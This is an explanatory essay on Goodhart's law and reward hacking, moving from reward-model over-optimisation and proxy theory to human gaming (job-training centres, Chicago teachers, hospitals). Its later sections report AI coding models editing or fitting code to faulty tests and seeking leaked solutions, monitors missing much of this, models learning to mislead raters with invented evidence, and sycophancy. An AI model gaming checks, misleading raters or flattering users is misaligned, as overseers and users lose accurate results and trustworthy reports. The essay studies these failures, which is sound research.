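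Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for *n* up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at the start, which is a known flaw.

Larger proxies lost less to over-optimisation, and β changed smoothly with their size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and beyond that more data helped. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

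They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length. Strong optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. They had seen language models do this in other experiments.

The KL penalty, which developers use to keep a policy close to its starting point, raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was much the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to reach the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

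Collecting fresh comparisons during training and fitting a new proxy to them should delay the fall. With *k* rounds of this, their formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, but they did not test this.

### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding a clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. Their model has a large set of possible answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two separate limits apply to any policy in this model:

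- A policy that stays within a KL budget of *K* nats can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2*K*).
- A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* different answers and gives no information about the rest. Even a perfect reader of the data can do no better than pick the best answer it covers, which is at most about σ√(2 log 2*M*) above average.

The smaller limit applies, so the attainable gain is roughly:

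$$\text{gain} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some choice of comparisons, starting policy and proxy comes within a constant factor of this limit. For the best of 1,000, which uses 5.9 nats, the formula allows a gain of at most 3.4 standard deviations, and selecting on true quality achieves 3.2.

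The formula also shows how many comparisons a given KL budget needs. If *p* is 1, a budget of 10 nats needs about 22,000 comparisons, and each additional nat multiplies that number by 2.7. With fewer comparisons, the extra optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 questions from a public collection of real users' requests, drew 600 answers to each and paired them, giving 300 comparisons per question. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding whole questions at a time. They then recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy could produce at any strength of selection on 128 new questions, with 8,192 answers each.

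For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80 per cent for a curve in √*M* and 57 per cent for a straight line in *M*. The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, when added random noise changed about a third of the preferences. The data clearly rule out fast growth, but they separate √(log *M*) from log *M* less well. For the smallest proxy, log *M* explained 99.0 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. For the two larger proxies without noise, √(log *M*) fitted significantly better.

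By the formula, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log *M*) from 2.83 to 3.55, so a hundred times as much data gives about a quarter more gain, provided the KL budget grows to match. If the gain were proportional to log *M*, it would rise by 58 per cent. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the percentages in the experiment would differ somewhat.

### What a gold reward model cannot show

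Both experiments measure success with another reward model, which limits what they show about people. Gao and colleagues used a gold model trained on human comparisons, so their experiment counts any bias the model learned from the raters, such as a liking for tidy answers, as true quality.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored one about a pothole highest, and its gold score was 0.55. The gold score therefore ranks the pothole above the sponge, but most people who know the riddle would disagree.

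The experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. A language model may have started to become less useful to people while its gold score was still rising, and these data cannot show how often that happens.

The set-up may also understate the gap it does measure. Gao and colleagues built their gold and proxy models on the same architecture, so the two may share mistakes that a person would not make. Their gold model also never contradicted itself, whereas people often disagree. Aouad and colleagues partly addressed this by using gold and proxy models from different developers and adding random noise to the preferences. But random noise averages out over many comparisons, unlike a mistake that most people share. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences to future work.

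### When two rankings disagree

Regressional Goodhart cannot explain the falling gold score, so the cause must lie in how the proxy and the true reward differ. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when optimising a proxy can lower the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

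Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no change that raises the proxy lowers the number of clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two clean.

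The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic on half of all days scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 a day to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 a day, so the proxy ranks the worse option higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The proof works by mixing the best policy with the worst, following the best with some chosen probability. For any third policy, some mixture matches its true reward and some mixture matches its proxy reward. If these are different mixtures, one halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the proxy is hackable. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that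 are already nearly optimal on the proxy.

If the robot has only a finite list of possible policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result by requiring policies that differ in more than one direction. The original required only two policies that behave differently, but when there are exactly two and they differ in true reward, any proxy that separates them must either agree with the true reward or reverse it.

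The test for hackability is strict because it counts even policies that training is very unlikely to find. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, but if such a policy exists, it counts against the robot's proxy because the policy has a low dishwashing score and a high true value. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. They cite earlier experiments in which deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

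*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically how training can go from agreement to disagreement. It represents each policy as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward is an arrow pointing in the direction that increases that reward fastest.

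Suppose a cleaning robot has four hours to divide between tidying and scrubbing. An hour of tidying is truly worth 1 and an hour of scrubbing 3, but the proxy scores tidying at 3 and scrubbing at 1. Drawn as arrows, the true values and the proxy's values are about 53 degrees apart. Starting from no work, training adds tidying and scrubbing in the ratio three to one, since that raises the proxy fastest. After three hours of tidying and one of scrubbing, the proxy is at 10 and the true value is at 6. The four hours are then used up, so the proxy can rise further only if tidying replaces scrubbing. Replacing that hour of scrubbing raises the proxy to 12 and lowers the true value to 4.

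The first stretch of training raises the true reward whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. Each time the policy runs into a limit, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward, which is more likely when the angle is larger. If an hour of tidying had truly been worth more than an hour of scrubbing, the last step would have raised the true value too.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. They made the proxies by blending pairs of random rewards, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real AI training goes wrong.

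### Errors with heavy tails

The geometric account concerns systematic differences between two rewards. Purely random error can also make quality fall if its extreme values are common enough. Suppose a test measures quality exactly, except that in one record in 10,000 a typing error adds somewhere between 100 and 10,000 points:

| Applicants | Chance of at least one typing error | Winner's expected quality |
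|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | About 0 |

Typing errors in the scores hardly matter when there are few candidates, but when there are very many, the winner is whoever's score was raised most by a typing error, and that person is on average no better than the other candidates.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that how badly over-optimisation turns out depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal.

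Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty offers no protection against heavy-tailed error. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above *t* is one in *t*³, so that scores above 1,000 turn up once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such answers once in a thousand raises its average score by about 1.5. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.013 nats, because 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before. With a normal distribution of the same spread, an equal rise would require about 1.5 nats, more than 100 times as much. More extreme versions of this policy can raise the average score by any amount with arbitrarily little divergence and almost no change in quality, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

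They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, expected quality grows without limit as the developer loosens the KL penalty, as long as quality itself has no upper limit. To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result for sequences of random tokens. They also searched for unusual inputs with very high scores. Using the best one for 1 per cent of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. The search could not cover every possible input, and both models were small by later standards.

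Selecting answers by score can do worse than not selecting only if the score's errors are related to quality. If the errors are independent of quality, a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear a given cut-off, however heavy the tail of the errors.

Kwa and colleagues think such a relationship explains the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Their example shows that an error can be dangerous even if it averages zero at every level of quality. In it, interviewers judge very good and very bad applicants perfectly but make large errors, with a standard deviation of 2, about anyone within one standard deviation of average. Applicants who score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. The average drops to 0.57 above 2 and to 0.32 above 4, because at that level mediocre applicants with lucky scores outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to 1. A reward model whose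 largest errors favour bad answers, such as very long ones, could push quality below the starting point.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking a measure that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking as optimisation of the proxy that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. A driverless car could break the link by blocking a slip road, which would keep the motorway fast but leave other drivers queuing to join it.

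Under this definition, the proxy gain minus a large enough penalty for distance from the base policy is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If the proxy gain exceeds that penalty, the new policy is better than the base policy. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty needs to be. Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance by chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence, and they compare the situations a policy reaches as well as its choices in each one. The choice of divergence matters most for rare events. In the example with one answer in a billion, the change with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000, so a chi-squared penalty would prevent it. In their four main test settings, which included traffic control and RLHF, penalising differences in the situations reached gave a better true reward than the standard penalty on choices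 alone.

### From worse to catastrophic

In catastrophic Goodhart, quality returns to where it started. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use "catastrophe" for a worse outcome, in which a highly capable system does much worse than if it had done nothing useful. Their theory covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the system achieves them.

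They compare two extremes. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit it, which would almost certainly be terrible for people. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold *V*† between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues prove that for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

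$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(V^{\dagger} \,\middle\|\, \varepsilon\right)$$

Here *p* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, for the outcome where that chance is highest. The small number ε is the typical value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. The last factor is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities *V*† and ε. This divergence is large when acceptable outcomes are rare. With *V*† at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, it is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits.

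The factor 1/*p* arises because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the designer has to identify enough acceptable outcomes that the agent can reach at least one. For an agent that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to identify millions or billions of outcomes.

The size of this requirement depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes come in clusters of equal value, and argue that the requirement is still enormous. That argument assumes that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. If a cluster of acceptable outcomes nearly always contained one the agent could reach,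 *p* would be close to 1 and the requirement would be modest.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some uninformed policies are better than others, then however little information a proxy can carry, some proxy at some level of optimisation pressure does better than uninformed behaviour. The theorem does not identify that level, which depends on the true reward that the designer could not write down.

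## Raising the score without doing the work

In the experiments with gold reward models, the proxy's score diverged from quality although nobody tampered with it. People and AI systems can also raise a score by gaming it, which means acting on the measurement rather than on what it measures.

Suppose a teacher's bonus depends on her pupils' scores in reading and maths. If she drops history and music to make time for the tested subjects, the scores rise because the pupils read and calculate better. This is distortion, because the harm is in the subjects she dropped. If the head teacher happens to give her the strongest class in the year, her scores are high and accurate, but they reflect the pupils' ability and not her teaching. If she alters the answer sheets after the exam, the scores rise although the pupils know no more than before, and only this third case is gaming.

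A second test that someone else gives and marks would expose the altered sheets. The pupils who spent all year on reading would do well again, and so would the strong class, but the class with the altered sheets would score lower.

Whether an action counts as gaming can depend on who does it. On a multiple-choice test with four options and no penalty for wrong answers, guessing on 12 blank questions adds three correct answers on average. This is gaming if the teacher fills in the blanks after the exam, but ordinary exam technique if the pupils do it themselves. Flattering a rater or using extra tokens to look busy is also gaming. Reward hacking, the usual term for AI systems, is broader because it covers any way of raising the reward signal without achieving the intended goal.

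### Job-training agencies and the calendar

In 1982 the US Congress set up a job-training programme for poor people, run by more than 620 local centres. It aimed for a lasting rise in participants' earnings, but measuring that means estimating what they would have earned without the training. One experiment that did so at 16 centres took seven years and cost over $21 million. The Department of Labor instead used the share of participants who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Centres that beat their standard on this measure received modest budget increases, and their staff chose when to close each case.

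Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept unsuccessful participants on their books for two or three years after last contact. The department therefore made centres close a case after 90 days without services. According to *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003), centres then typically closed a case on the last day of training if the participant had a job, on the first day of work if the participant found one within the 90 days, and otherwise on day 90. The average employment rate would have been 20 per cent lower if centres had reported every participant's status on the last day of training.

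Some of that difference is real, since people did find work during the 90 days, perhaps with the centre's help. The end of the financial year gives clearer evidence of gaming. Suppose the standard is 64 per cent, and a centre has closed 100 cases, 66 of them with jobs. It has ten more jobless participants whose 90 days run into the next year. Closing their cases now would cut its rate to 60 per cent and lose it the award, so it waits. A centre with 85 successes in 100 can close all ten, still score 77 per cent, and start the new year without them. A centre with 50 successes has already missed the standard, so it can close them too without losing an award.

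Training centres usually closed jobless participants' cases sooner when the centre was far above or far below the performance standard. Changing when a case closes takes up staff time and doesn't affect whether anybody has a job. The centres that did this most raised participants' earnings least. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke conclude that the gaming harmed the programme's true goal. The link with earnings is weaker evidence than the timing of closures, because centres that trained people badly might also have had more reason to game.

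In 1990 the department began measuring employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed, which made the closing date matter less. Courty and Marschke surveyed the centres that had taken part in the experiment. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part of the survey said that case managers had begun following participants through the three months. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing, and case managers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month, after which contact stopped. The help was real, but much of it did more to keep participants employed until the measurement date than to improve their skills.

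In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that the programme's short-run measures had a weak and sometimes perverse relationship with long-run effects. They also found that the centres' tendency to choose easy cases made little difference to efficiency.

Researchers seldom see gaming directly. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose comparing how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after people are rewarded for it. A weaker relationship afterwards suggests gaming, and they found this in data from a public organisation. The test is less specific than a second exam, because the relationship can also weaken when people honestly shift their effort towards measured work.

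### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on an annual multiple-choice test from 1993 to 2000, in more than 40,000 classes.

They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and then grew unusually little, or fell, the next. They also looked for unlikely patterns of answers. In one class, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine hard questions in a row near the end of the test.

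Large swings in scores and strange answers can each occur by chance, so the estimate of cheating depends on how often they occur together. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classes have the most extreme swings and 50 have the strangest answers. If the two signs were unrelated, two or three classes would be expected to show both. If 14 do, cheating probably explains about 11 of them. Using real data and several cut-offs, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating affected 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classes on any one subject test, and at least 4 to 5 per cent on one or more of the four tests in a year.

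Jacob and Levitt's estimate of cheating is probably low. When they simulated crude cheating by changing a block of six answers for half of a class, their method caught a little over half of the cases. It caught fewer when they spread the changes around.

They also checked that they were not mistaking distortion for gaming. A teacher who spends months on fractions might have a class that gives oddly similar answers about fractions. But the suspicious answers in the flagged classes were no more likely than those in other classes to fall within one topic. Classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns, which suggest good teaching, also kept most of their gains the following year, while the suspicious classes lost most of theirs.

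Cheating increased when the stakes rose. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards it began holding back pupils in some grades if they failed the test. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation rule raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, compared with an overall base rate of 1.1 per cent. Classes well above average showed no significant change. Schools on probation could be closed and their staff replaced, but the city had not done this to any elementary school.

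In 2002 the school system used the method to choose classes for a second test, which its own specially trained staff gave under tight control. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), also by Jacob and Levitt, reports the results for 117 classes. In reading, classes with both large gains and suspicious answers lost 16.2 points within weeks, more than the roughly 15 points pupils normally gain in a year. Classes with large gains but normal answers rose slightly. Randomly chosen classes lost 2.3 points across reading and maths, so lower effort on a test that did not count explains little of the fall. Maths results were similar but less stark.

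### Real and apparent gains in hospitals

When a measure is gamed, part of the change in it can still be real improvement. The US government penalises hospitals when too many patients are readmitted soon after discharge. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that the penalty affected more and less strongly to separate its effect from other changes. Hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions over the period. About half of the decrease came from better care, and the rest from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Deaths from heart attacks also fell.

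A returning patient whom the hospital treats and sends home does not add to the readmission count, even if better care the first time would have avoided the visit. Selective admission is not always harmful, since some of these patients may not have needed a bed. But a regulator who credited the whole fall in readmissions to better care would overstate the improvement by a factor of two.

A hospital can also reduce its penalty by recording more of its patients' existing conditions, because the penalty adjusts for how ill they are. If a hospital readmits 20 patients and the formula predicts 20, its ratio is 1. Recording more conditions for the same patients might raise the prediction to 22, which would lower the ratio to 0.91 with no change in anybody's health. *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2019), a commentary, cites growing evidence that much of the early improvement in adjusted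 rates came from this kind of recording.

Gaming a target does not have to cancel its benefit. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) studied the four-hour limit on waits in English emergency departments. The limit distorted doctors' decisions, but patient deaths fell by 14 per cent, and the evidence strongly suggested that this was because of shorter waits, not extra admissions.

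### Coding models and their tests

When developers train a coding model on automatic tests, they give it a software project and a description of a problem, and reward it if its code passes. Passing the tests without solving the problem is equivalent to altering an answer sheet.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured exactly how often models cheat on coding tests. They changed tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a program that identifies prime numbers to reject 7, and told models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. Code that follows the instructions fails these tests, so any model that passes has cheated. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code to fit them.

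When one expected result was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and on 2.9 per cent of short programming problems from LiveCodeBench. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's models showed less improvement.

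These rates describe what a model does when no honest pass exists, which is less common in ordinary work. They also depend heavily on the set-up. The table gives results for tasks in which two tests contradict each other:

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Software repairs | 66% | 54% |
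| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Software repairs | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and report a fault | GPT-5 | Software repairs | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and report a fault | o3 | Software repairs | 49% | 12% |

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models resubmit after a failure raised honest passes from 80 to 83 per cent on average, and cheating from 33 to 38 per cent.

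*SpecBench* (2026) uses a method closer to Chicago's second exam. The agent sees tests of separate features, while the researchers withhold tests that combine those features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The gap also grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. *SpecBench* treats the gap as reward hacking, but some of it is probably due to honest mistakes, which are more likely when many features have to work together.

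Evidence on whether newer models cheat less is mixed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, found cheating rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The older GPT-4o's rate was only 0.9 per cent, so age alone does not explain the differences.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran nine coding models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, three times on each of 20 tasks from three large open-source projects. Gui had removed the answers and cut off internet access, then read the record of every run. Nearly every model still tried to find the existing solution instead of working it out, usually after getting stuck in an honest attempt. The models rarely did this on easy problems.

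Gui counts attempts, none of which could succeed, on tasks chosen for their difficulty, so the near-universal rate of attempts does not contradict the zeros in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Some of these attempts may also be innocent. One task was to repair a software package's dependency, and looking up the installed packages could be part of that job. The benchmarks use different models, tasks and definitions, so their figures do not form a trend. The comparison among Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* is better evidence of progress, but it covers only one developer's models up to 2025.

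### Faults to fix or a lasting problem

Gui attributes this behaviour to training environments that accidentally contained the answers, which taught models to search for them. If Gui is right, developers can remove much of the behaviour by cleaning up the environments. Gui's evidence shows how trained models behave but not how they would have behaved after cleaner training, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

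Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. If each reward is worth 1, a model that solves a problem 60 per cent of the time by working through it at length earns 0.6 on average, while a short guess earns at least 1 even if it is wrong. Training therefore favours the guess, although both rewards measure something the developer wants. Reducing the reward for brevity delayed the collapse into guessing in their experiments but did not prevent it.

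Li and colleagues instead gave credit for brevity only when the answer was correct. One small model then solved 58.1 per cent of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0 per cent when they added the two rewards together. Answers were still 44 per cent shorter than after training on correctness alone. The fix depends on a sound check of correctness.

Wang and colleagues regard reward hacking as an "inevitable consequence" of reducing complicated goals to a simple score. A checker that examines only the final answer to a maths problem gives the same mark to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Fixing one gap leaves others, and stronger models are better at finding them. Wang and Huang similarly argue that checks cannot keep pace with the growing number of tools.

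The argument shows that gaps in the tests will remain, though not that models will use them often. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent even though the tests were just as flawed. But under strict instructions it still cheated on more than half of the software repairs, which are closer to the long tasks that developers now give to agents.

The job-training programme suggests a position between the two. The 90-day rule stopped centres from keeping unsuccessful trainees enrolled for years, and the three-month follow-up gave them less to gain from choosing the closing date. Each change dealt with a real fault, but staff then found new ways to raise the next measure. Courty and Marschke's explanation is that local staff learn every day how to raise a measure, while its designers see the problem only after the measure is in use. They conclude that a measurement system needs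 continued monitoring and revision. The same probably holds for AI training, since a developer can't anticipate every way to pass a test before a model has tried it.

### What makes gaming costly

Most Chicago classes showed no sign of cheating, even though punishment was extremely rare. *Rotten Apples* found only two known cases of discipline. Conscience is a plausible reason, but the data cannot distinguish it from fear, lack of opportunity or satisfaction with existing scores.

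Colleagues also made cheating harder. Most teachers swapped classes for the exam, but third-grade teachers could test their own pupils, and those who did were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat. But colleagues can take part too, and the retests pointed to cheating organised by administrators in at least two schools. The school system then investigated 29 classes. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, it fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

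A model has no job to lose and no legal liability. Instructions can partly substitute for conscience, but GPT-5's behaviour depended on their exact wording, whereas a teacher's reluctance to alter answer sheets does not usually depend on how the exam rules are worded. An honest alternative, such as stopping to report a faulty test, also helps. A model loses little by doing this, but a teacher with a failing class has no similar option.

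Agents do not reliably stop each other from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studies groups of agents in 17 experiments, using 20,111 agents from six leading models. Each agent worked on a problem with a faulty test and was allowed to stop and explain. Some had teammates planted by the researchers. As the title indicates, cheating can spread through such groups.

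The main penalty developers can impose is a lower reward when they catch a model cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors that read the record of a run caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on software repairs. A penalty based on such a monitor would leave much of the cheating on repairs unpunished. Wang and colleagues warn that when models and their evaluators adapt to each other in training, they often develop shared blind spots. While a cheating teacher affects one class, a developer may run thousands of copies of a model that learned to cheat in training.

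## Ratings by people

Automatic tests work only where a program can check the result. For most other work, employers and AI developers ask a person to score the result, and that person rarely sees the whole job. A customer sees that the tap has stopped dripping but not the new joint inside the wall, and someone comparing two chatbot answers can't tell from the text alone whether either is true.

A rating records one person's approval, at one moment, on one scale. A plumber's customer might give five stars right after a repair and one star months later, when the joint fails. A stricter customer might give the same job four stars, and a customer who has only a thumbs-up button cannot report that the work was good but late.

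### When the rater cannot check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes a model better or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. One learned from people's earlier judgements of such arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. In the second task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward when they passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple tests.

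New raters then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong work that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
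| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

After training, the models' work was correct only slightly more often. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the passage, and to write programs that were harder to read but contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

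These raters had not supplied the training rewards, so the models had learned tricks that worked on people in general. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. Every rater had a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors they would have avoided with more time.

### A liking for agreement

Raters can also prefer a wrong answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when the facts call for a correction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

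To find out whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of human choices. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

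The same problem appeared in ChatGPT in 2025. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes behind the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

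OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it first had liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

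The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault because both it and the new reward signal largely measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI said in its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block a release over such concerns even when user trials look good. Its explanation was an early assessment, though, and gave no figures to separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

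### How much ratings explain

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. They consider questions in which the user states a false belief. A little optimisation makes the model endorse the belief more often if the reward model, on average, scores endorsements above corrections, and less often if it scores corrections higher.

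The size of the effect depends on how often the model endorsed the false belief before training. Suppose the reward model scores every endorsing answer half a point higher than every correcting one. A model that endorsed the belief 40 per cent of the time will do so 64 per cent of the time after training with the KL penalty β at 0.5, and 89 per cent of the time with β at 0.2. A model that began at 1 per cent will reach only about 3 and 11 per cent respectively.

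Shapira and colleagues then generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each of many such questions and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger samples made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. The average change can therefore be small even when the change on particular questions is large.

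*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) measured raters' bias towards agreeable answers by having an AI grader score how agreeable each answer was in three collections of human choices. In the collection Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

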